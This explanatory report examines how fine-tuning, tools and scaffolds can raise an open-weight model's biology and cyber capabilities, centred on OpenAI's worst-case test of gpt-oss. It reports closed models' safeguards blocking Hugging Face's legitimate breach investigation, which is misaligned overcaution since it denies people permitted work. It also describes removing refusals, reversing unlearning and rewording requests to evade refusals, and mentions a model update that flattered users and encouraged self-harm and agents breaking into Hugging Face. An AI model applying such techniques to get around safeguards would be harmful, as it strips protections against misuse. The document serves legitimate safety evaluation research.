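# How far specialised data, tools and inference methods can raise an open-weight model's biology and cyber capabilities

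## Why a released model's test scores can understate what it can be made to do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that a language model uses to turn input text into output text. Large models have billions of them. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up about 61 gigabytes and the model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Meta and Google have also published open-weight models. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, although people often call the models "open source" (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

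A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers its developer controls. Users send it questions but don't have the weights, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban accounts. A developer can also publish filters alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

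Local control also makes open weights attractive, because organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises and researchers can study a model's internal workings directly. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while accepting that the models carry "real and distinct risks". CBS News reported the letter in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

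A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Taking the file down would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about open weights in general, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies. The developer therefore has to assess an open model's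 dangers before release, including those of modified versions that nobody has built yet.

### What a user can add to a downloaded model

Suppose someone wants a model that answers chemistry homework questions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and it absorbs a good deal of chemistry in the process. But a model with only this training may well respond to a homework question with another question, because worksheets list questions one after another.

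Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model imitates example answers. For example, a user collects chemistry homework questions with good worked solutions and adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles those solutions. The model quickly learns the form of an answer and also learns some chemistry, but the quality of the examples limits how much it can learn.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts, so it doesn't need worked solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker compares each result with the answer key, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model succeeds more often when it writes out the units, it learns to write them out without being told to. OpenAI used RL to teach gpt-oss to reason in writing before it answers and to use tools.

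The remaining steps don't change the weights. With tool use, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The homework model can then look up a boiling point or calculate a molar mass exactly. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. For a long worksheet, it might give the model one question at a time, store the result of question 4 because question 5 depends on it, and prompt the model to check its units before submitting. Inference-time computation is the computing used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. The user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it answer the same question ten times and taking the most frequent answer.

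Elicitation is evaluators' term for any method of getting a model to show more of the capability it has or could readily acquire. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cites research comparing the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training.

### Why the released version gives only a lower bound

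OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b show how much a score depends on settings, even when the weights stay the same. Users can set the model's reasoning level to low, medium or high and run it with or without tools. The scores below are percentages on a school mathematics competition (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a very hard general examination (Humanity's Last Exam).

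| Test | Low, no tools | Low, with tools | High, no tools | High, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

The same model file scores 50.4% or 97.9% on the mathematics test, depending on its settings. On the science questions, longer reasoning added 13 points and tools added at most one. Tools probably help more with mathematics because code does arithmetic well, whereas science questions often require understanding that neither code nor a quick search provides. These settings all came with the model, and an outsider can go well beyond them.

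A model's success rate on a given test depends on its configuration, meaning its weights, tools, scaffold and inference-time computation. The best an actor can achieve is the highest success rate among all the configurations within its budget. The released version is always one of these, so its score can't exceed that maximum and may fall below it. The score alone doesn't show how large the gap is.

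Closed models have a weaker form of the same problem, because evaluators can try only a few of the possible inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour evaluators find is therefore a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. The paper proposes testing models by modifying their weights, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load.

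Simulated tampering gives what Tse and colleagues call "tighter upper bounds" only in a loose sense. The score of each modified version an evaluator builds is a lower bound on what the model can be made to do. It is also an upper bound only if the evaluator's skill, data and computing at least match the adversary's, and deciding whether they do takes judgement about people as well as measurement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that some way of improving a model's performance will always remain, so no clear boundary marks when an evaluator has done enough. It also warns that a technique discovered after release may reveal that the safeguards were insufficient. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after their release. The developer of a closed model can respond to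 such a discovery with new safeguards, but for an open model it comes too late. This is why METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggests adding a safety margin to evaluation results to allow for later improvements.

Scores can also overstate what the released model can do. If the test questions were in its training data, the model may recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems.

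Developers have been slow to test modified versions of their open-weight models. Earlier releases mostly came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) says the "one key flaw" of such figures is that they describe only the released version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests before release that include deliberate retraining for harm. Yet Casper and colleagues found no tests of modified versions in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. The only model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release was gpt-oss.

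### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose the homework model takes a 20-question quiz and gets 9 right. It declined to answer four questions because they mentioned corrosive acids, and its safety training had taught it to avoid anything similar. It got four wrong because its training had barely covered the topic. On the last three, it set up the problem correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or stopped halfway. Any mix of these failures would give the same 45% score, but the mix determines how far the score can rise and what it would take to raise it.

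The division into refusal, missing knowledge or skill, and poor use of a skill the model has simplifies a scheme from METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix removes it on nearly any task, and includes ethical refusals, "laziness" and faulty tooling in this category. "Real" failures, such as a lack of expertise, have no obvious fix. METR classes some poor choices, such as using the wrong tool, separately as "tradeoffs", because correcting them on one task may cause problems on another. It had not tested whether these categories work in practice, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

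The steps described earlier act on the three reasons unequally.

| Step | Refusal | Missing knowledge or skill | Poor use of a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Can remove it | Adds what the examples contain | Teaches format and working habits |
| Reinforcement learning | Can remove it, if scoring rewards compliance | Builds on partial skill; helps little where every attempt fails | Strong effect: reinforces the habits that lead to correct answers |
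| Tool use | No direct effect | Supplies facts through search | Replaces error-prone mental arithmetic |
| Scaffold | No direct effect | Little, unless it brings in documents | Keeps track of long tasks and prompts checks |
| Inference-time computation | Little | Little: repeated guessing does not supply a missing fact | Gives room to find and correct slips |

When a model refuses to answer, evaluators cannot tell whether the other two reasons also apply. Nobody can tell whether the homework model knew the answers to the four acid questions until it attempts them. Evaluators therefore use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests. On one of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to answer, so the score does not measure its ability in biology. Refusals also obstruct legitimate work. CBS News reported that when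 Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, the safeguards of closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack, and the company turned to open-weight models instead.

Missing knowledge is hard to diagnose because a model can behave as if ignorant while the knowledge is still in its weights. Che and colleagues tested "unlearning", a family of methods meant to erase a subject from a trained model. The method with the best overall result cut an open model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about sensitive biology from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The most effective modification of the model's weights or internal activations then raised accuracy back to 66%, which indicates that the method had suppressed the knowledge without removing most of it.

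Leaving a subject out of the pretraining data is a more thorough safeguard, but giving the model the missing information can still defeat it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions on them when it received a text containing the answer. Finding the right text is a separate skill. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

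Mistakes in sorting fixable failures from real limits of the model distort the result in both directions, as METR acknowledges in the overview of its evaluation resources. An evaluator overestimates what elicitation could achieve by dismissing a wrong answer as a slip when the model didn't know the chemistry, and underestimates it by treating a fixable software fault as a limit of the model.

### Removing refusals and raising capability

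Anti-refusal training makes a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. If the homework model now attempts the four acid questions and gets three right, its score rises from 9 to 12 without any new knowledge of chemistry. It will still get the questions on the unfamiliar topic wrong until someone trains it on that topic or gives it a textbook. Wallace and colleagues therefore separate anti-refusal training from training to raise capability in biology and cybersecurity. Their anti-refusal training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero, while general science scores held steady.

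Removing a model's refusals takes little expertise in biology or security, and one person can do it and share the result. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common search term for versions with their refusals removed, so ordinary users can download one instead of making it themselves. Raising capability in a specialised field, by contrast, requires suitable data, a way of scoring answers and enough computing power. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of an obstacle the data presents.

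Higher capability also does not require a malicious trainer. Much of the relevant skill is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A university group might train an open model to find errors in laboratory protocols, and a security firm might train one to find flaws in its clients' software. Wallace and colleagues therefore count gains that are a by-product of ordinary training in science or cybersecurity among the ways a released model could become more dangerous. A higher score does not establish marginal risk, which depends on whether such gains add to what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakens a model's safety training, so it may refuse less often. A company that adapts an open model to its own laboratory records and then publishes the result may thus unintentionally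 release a version that is better at biology and less likely to refuse.

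## How OpenAI designed its worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published their worst-case study of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, and it later appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The study introduced the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for training a model further, as an adversary might, to estimate its worst-case capability. The team applied MFT to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but the team thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level there and doubted that some extra training would change this.

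The team could remove the model's refusals with little loss of capability. It was harder to estimate how far an adversary could raise that capability, and the estimate depends on which adversary the evaluators assume.

### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect biology or cybersecurity data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed the adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

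Assuming an expert adversary raises the estimate. The team used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few outsiders are likely to have anything as good. The team also ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning level throughout. But it put most of its effort into reinforcement learning and gave the model only basic browser and terminal tools. Other researchers have had better results with scaffolds that divide a task among several copies of a model, so an adversary who combined good training with a better scaffold might get more from gpt-oss than the team estimated.

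Access to specialised data also raises the estimate. According to the study, assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns what novices can do with a model, but with open weights, a novice could download a version that a specialist has trained. A test limited to data that a novice could assemble would miss this route. OpenAI still used a fairly small amount of data, which left out some relevant skills, and both limits lower the estimate.

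A seven-figure computing budget is far more than a hobbyist has and far less than a government or a large technology company could spend, so the estimate is more likely to hold for small groups than for states. Wallace and colleagues give the figure as an example of what the adversary could afford, and it does not show how much computing their own experiments used.

OpenAI assumes that the adversary cannot train a comparable model from scratch. This excludes people who would gain little from the release because they could build their own gpt-oss. Money alone does not separate these people from the assumed adversary, though. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. That is a seven-figure sum, like the adversary's assumed budget. The adversary may therefore mostly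 lack know-how, training data and money for failed attempts.

An adversary could also go beyond modest further training without starting from scratch. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and an adversary could continue the pretraining on such material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might add capability that reinforcement learning does not. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, notes that an adversary with a modest budget could instead start from a version that a biology start-up had extensively retrained and released. OpenAI's assumptions exclude this case from the estimate.

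### High capability and the open-weight frontier

OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The question about High capability concerns absolute risk, the total risk a model poses regardless of what other models are available. The question about the open-weight frontier concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing open models. The two questions can have different answers. If several open models had already reached High, another model at that level might add little risk. A model could also be well ahead of every other open model but still too weak to reach High.

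OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines High as a level that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework then gives a more specific definition for each field:

- In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help has to go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
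- In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out operations at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

Because the 2021 baseline predates current chatbots, the developer of an open-weight model cannot argue that its model is below High merely because a rival's model already offers the same help. That argument is relevant instead to the question about the frontier.

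Under the framework, a model that reaches High capability needs robust safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it. This requirement would be hard to meet for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues set out to measure how gpt-oss compares with existing models, how much stronger elicitation could add, and how easily other people could do the same. The researchers who run the tests do not decide whether a model has reached High, and Wallace and colleagues say their paper makes no final determination of the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees the framework, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

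OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, and by the time of the gpt-oss study it was treating one of them, ChatGPT Agent, as High. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues judged every frontier model they had evaluated to be well below High. That is no longer true of closed models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI is also revising the definitions of these levels, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the verdict on gpt-oss is based on the 2025 definitions.

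### The comparison models

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 rather than directly testing whether a novice could create a biological threat. It had released o3, a closed model, earlier in 2025 and had judged it to be below High in both fields. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well. This reasoning holds only if the tests measure the abilities that matter and OpenAI classified o3 correctly. If gpt-oss had clearly beaten o3, the comparison would not have shown whether it had reached High, because the threshold is an unknown distance above o3.

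The study used different comparisons in the two fields.

| Comparison | Field | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, helpful-only | Biology | Does not refuse | Upper reference |
| o3, production version | Cybersecurity | As released | Only reference model |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Biology | No malicious fine-tuning | Existing open-weight frontier |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Biology | Commercial service, apparently built on DeepSeek R1 | Rough guide to what browsing adds to an open model |
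| Human experts | Biology, where available | PhD-level specialists | Expert-level performance |

In biology, the production version of o3 would have been a poor reference because it refuses some of the questions. A person determined to misuse it might get around these refusals by rewording a harmful request or splitting it into parts that seem harmless. Wallace and colleagues therefore treated the helpful-only version's score as an approximate upper limit on what an adversary could already get from o3.

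In cybersecurity, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, and removing its refusals would have made little difference. The team had no human scores in this field, but expected that a security professional could solve most of the individual challenges and all of the exercises in emulated networks. It therefore took a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but did not take a good score as proof of High capability.

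The study cannot show whether gpt-oss moved the open-weight frontier in cybersecurity, because o3 was the only reference model used there. The paper's question about the frontier mentions both biology and cybersecurity, while the model card limits the question to biology.

The biology comparison has a different weakness. OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune the rival open models in the same way or give them the same tools. When those models refused to answer, OpenAI used prompts that got around the refusals, but it did not try to make the models better at biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 50% to 60% on a test and a rival scores 58% as released. gpt-oss would appear to be two points ahead, even though the rival might have reached 65% with the same training.

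Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their figures understate the rivals' worst case. This makes for a stricter test of whether gpt-oss advances the frontier, because it makes the release look like a bigger advance than it was. If an unmodified rival still keeps up, gpt-oss probably adds little. The same figures are a poor guide to how dangerous the rivals could become, and they are not a valid ranking of open models by worst-case capability.

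How much gpt-oss advanced the open-weight frontier also depends on the date of the comparison. OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI tested them and judged them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The release then looked like a smaller advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could raise the frontier to High without any one release standing out, so they recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

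### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and scaffolds, and could question the researchers for an hour. The results they saw at that stage came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the team had first tried the method. The reviewers could still influence the experiments on gpt-oss, which OpenAI ran after hearing their advice.

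METR says OpenAI asked for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. The time limit ruled out slower projects, such as collecting a large new dataset. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or take a view on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI says reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, created a troubleshooting test from protocols not available online, and updated a virology test. It also reported refusals separately from other failures and tried a stronger scaffold in cybersecurity.

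OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- One reviewer wanted every evaluation to use a scaffold that generates several candidates and selects the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from repeating it everywhere.
- Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
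- OpenAI also declined to calculate how far open models could fill in for closed ones where the closed ones refuse. Closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in tasks that made up most of the tests, so it thought the result would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and one only partly addressed. Its counts of how many of the 17 OpenAI adopted are inconsistent. METR writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated 9 of them, but the card's figure covers urgent recommendations from all the reviewers. METR's own table lists eight as adopted, of which five concern elicitation, two additional tests and one other information.

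### The unpublished criteria for High

Only METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High remained open. METR asked, for example, which expert scores a model would have to exceed and why ProtocolQA was part of the assessment. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so to an outsider it looked as if this one test might decide whether a model counted as High.

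On ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained that the benchmark measures error detection, which the other benchmarks could not. It did not publish criteria for High, replying that it decides through a "holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper was out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had recorded in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

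Using judgement is defensible because the tests only approximate the real danger and can be faulty. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI had to correct it and run the models again. Under a rigid pass mark, that error would have directly affected the classification. METR accepts that fixed thresholds become awkward when developers add new tests. It suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, provided it shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

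Without published criteria, however, outsiders cannot check whether a result below High was a narrow miss or a clear one. The model card gives expert scores for individual tests but does not explain how they combine into a verdict, and the choice of expert score can matter a great deal. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the 80% that the experts achieved when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. Readers cannot tell which comparison counted for more. Pre-registration is meant to prevent a developer from changing its criteria after seeing the results, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did so without seeing the original criteria.

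METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account of the review before publication. METR says that its conclusions stayed the same and that it made one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The deleted passage was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria.

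## Specialised biology data and what it added

Biology data can raise a model's test score in several ways, and not all of them make the model more useful in a laboratory. The data may contain facts the model never learned. It may also give the model practice with a type of question. For example, some exam questions have several right answers and give no mark if one is left out. A model can learn from examples to include them all without learning any biology. Data can also target a known weakness. If a model keeps misreading graphs, a few hundred graph exercises will probably help it more than another textbook would.

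Good biology data is scarce because someone has to check the answers. Software can confirm that a program runs or that a sum is correct, but finding out whether a suggested change would rescue a failed experiment takes a laboratory, or a person who has done similar work. Wallace and colleagues write that data for advanced capabilities needs careful curation by specialists, and one of their tests gives an idea of the work involved. Scientists with PhDs wrote out more than 100 laboratory procedures they had carried out themselves, and only 52 passed the quality checks. With three questions for each procedure, this produced 156 questions, which is very few by the standards of model training.

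The team fine-tuned the model on public question sets, private sets it had made partly with specialists, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It included the exercises because the model trailed experts most at this task in early experiments. METR (2025) had also recommended training on material closer to OpenAI's test of this skill.

### What the biology tests measure

OpenAI relied on four main tests. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins that cover skills needed both by ordinary researchers and by someone developing a biological weapon. The released gpt-oss refused often only on the long-form test.

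| Test | Format | What it measures | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers, marked against a detailed rubric | Knowledge and planning related to the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Know-how that people usually get from colleagues or from practice | 63% and 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions with short written answers | Fixing an error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% and 54% |
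| TroubleshootingBench | 52 questions with short written answers | Fixing an error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% |

The tests differ in how much reading could help a model answer the questions. ProtocolQA takes common procedures from the internet and introduces a serious error into each. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not online, and the errors concern physical steps that written instructions seldom describe in full. Some of the tacit knowledge questions require finding the right researchers or papers, while others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

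Language models marked the written answers. For the long-form test, OpenAI compared its automated marker with a trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric after the expert's feedback. A rubric that gives credit for each relevant point favours a system that can write at length on any topic. This may be one reason experts scored only about 20% on a test where the models scored more than 60% once they stopped refusing.

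OpenAI set the other expert scores by having 19 scientists take ProtocolQA and 12 take TroubleshootingBench. All had PhDs and laboratory experience. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile, the score that about a fifth of the experts exceed. In a group of 12, the third- or fourth-best person's score roughly determines this threshold, so changing one or two participants could shift it noticeably.

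A consensus score instead marks the experts' most common answers as if one person had given them. It is usually higher than most individual scores because people tend to make different mistakes.

OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% score on ProtocolQA differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus score and adds a median of 42%. The 80th percentile seems the more natural reading, because a consensus, or most common, answer is hard to define when people write in their own words. gpt-oss scored below even the median, so the choice of label doesn't change the conclusion about it.

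The choice of baseline matters much more on the tacit knowledge test, where every model scored above the experts' 80th percentile (63%) but below their consensus score (80%). The paper gives only the consensus score, while the model card gives both. METR seems to have used the 80th percentile when it observed that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests.

### Where the improvement came from

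Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss as released, then with its refusals removed, then with a browser as well, and finally with the biology data too. The table gives the percentages from their charts. The version of o3 in the table also had its refusals removed and could browse. The three other open models had no browser and no extra training.

| Model | Long-form | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
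|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, default | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browser | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browser, biology data | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browser | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
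| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

The long-form score rose from 0% to 71.5%, and removing refusals accounts for 62.5 points of that. Anti-refusal training does not aim to teach biology, so the released model probably had most of the relevant knowledge already. In the team's published graph, the long-form score climbs during training from near zero to well above the expert baseline. Most of that climb comes from the model starting to answer, though the graph could be misread as showing a model rapidly learning biology.

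The default model seldom refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals could not help much. The score fell by 4 points on ProtocolQA and changed by a point or less on the other two. The fall may be chance, or the training may have slightly damaged a skill. Much of the later improvement on ProtocolQA made up for this fall, and the final model finished just 1.7 points above the default.

Browsing added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on the long-form questions, 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. This pattern fits the design of the tests, since a browser can help find the right paper or researcher but not a procedure that nobody has put online.

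The biology data then added 4.6 points on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on tacit knowledge. The average gain was about 2 points, half as much as browsing added. Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

Some of these gains are too small to separate from chance. The 1.1-point gain on TroubleshootingBench equals about half a question, and the 2.6-point gain on ProtocolQA equals about three questions. The team acknowledges that the margins of error on some of its tests are several points wide.

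The order of the steps may also make the data look less useful than it is, because teaching a model a fact it can already look up adds little to its score. The data might have added more to a model working offline, but the charts include no version of gpt-oss with the biology data and without a browser.

### The weakness that targeted data did not fix

The team added data specifically to correct a weakness in only one skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures, and gpt-oss remained well below the experts at it. On ProtocolQA, the default model scored 27.5 points below the experts' 54%, and all the fine-tuning together narrowed that gap by 1.7 points. On TroubleshootingBench, it narrowed a 13.4-point gap by 2.7 points.

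A stronger starting model made a much bigger difference. o3 scored 11 points higher than the fully trained gpt-oss on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points higher on TroubleshootingBench. It still scored below the experts' median on ProtocolQA and below their 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench.

The targeted data may have helped so little because OpenAI had too few exercises, or because the errors in them were unlike those in the tests. The skill may also depend on experience that scientists rarely write down, in which case more text of the same kind would not help much. OpenAI did not vary the amount or quality of the data, so its results do not show which of these explanations are right. An adversary with better data might therefore do better than OpenAI did.

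TroubleshootingBench was a useful check on whether the exercises had taught the model only the style of ProtocolQA. If they had, its ProtocolQA score should have risen while its TroubleshootingBench score stayed flat. Both scores rose slightly, but by too little to show whether the model had learned more than that style.

A model can also score low on TroubleshootingBench and still give useful advice. Most of the experts scored below 36.4%, although all had PhDs and laboratory experience. A failed experiment can have several plausible causes, so a scientist may suggest a reasonable one and still miss the error that the question's author had in mind. Models and experts can still be compared fairly because they faced the same questions, but the percentages do not directly measure how often the advice would work.

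TroubleshootingBench was also where gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open models. The fully trained version scored 7.3 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528, the best of the three other models tested. Most of that lead was already present in the default version, which scored 4.6 points more than DeepSeek. On the long-form questions, two of the other models, which had not been fine-tuned, scored slightly higher than the fully trained gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues consider those differences within the noise.

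The gap between gpt-oss and o3 on the tacit knowledge test is also too small to matter, and OpenAI's accounts of it conflict. o3 is about a point ahead in the charted figures and is the best performer according to the model card, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss is a point ahead in the text of the paper.

### How gpt-oss did on SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, one of the outside reviewers, worked with OpenAI on four further tests, which cover knowledge of selected pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and expertise that few biologists have. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

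The lead over DeepSeek is uncertain because the tests used Perplexity's commercial service in place of a version of DeepSeek that could browse. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that this browsing setup made the comparison less reliable. The tests also did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so the lead is only over the best open model available when SecureBio began testing.

The two documents also describe the comparison with o3 differently. According to the model card, SecureBio found that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This can be true even if the average scores were similar, because the paper's average covers the four automated tests, whereas the model card summarises a wider assessment that also included longer tasks, work with tools and manual probing by specialists.

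The expert baseline on the virology test depends heavily on the questions. On an earlier version with 350 questions, the human average was 40%, and every model OpenAI tested exceeded it. On the updated version, the average expert scored 22%. Many of the updated questions include images from laboratory work, which gpt-oss cannot read, so the paper uses only the 101 questions that do not need an image. The 22% comes from the full updated set, including questions with images, so it is only a rough guide to how experts would do on the text-only questions. Being unable to read images would also make the model less useful in a real laboratory, where people often have to judge what they see.

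All these results describe models from mid-2025. SecureBio has since run the same four tests on a newer model before its release, and the model achieved the highest virology score SecureBio had recorded. On the tests of pathogens and molecular biology, only Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 scored higher, and only after SecureBio corrected their scores for refusals. These two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and the corrected scores count only the questions they answered, to avoid treating a refusal as a lack of knowledge. However, the questions they answered may be easier than the ones they refused.

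### Whether training can restore biology a model never learned

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. If the cuts had left large gaps in the model's knowledge, an adversary might gain a lot by filling them.

To test whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had reduced its biology capability, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general science and mathematics. OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models did about equally well.

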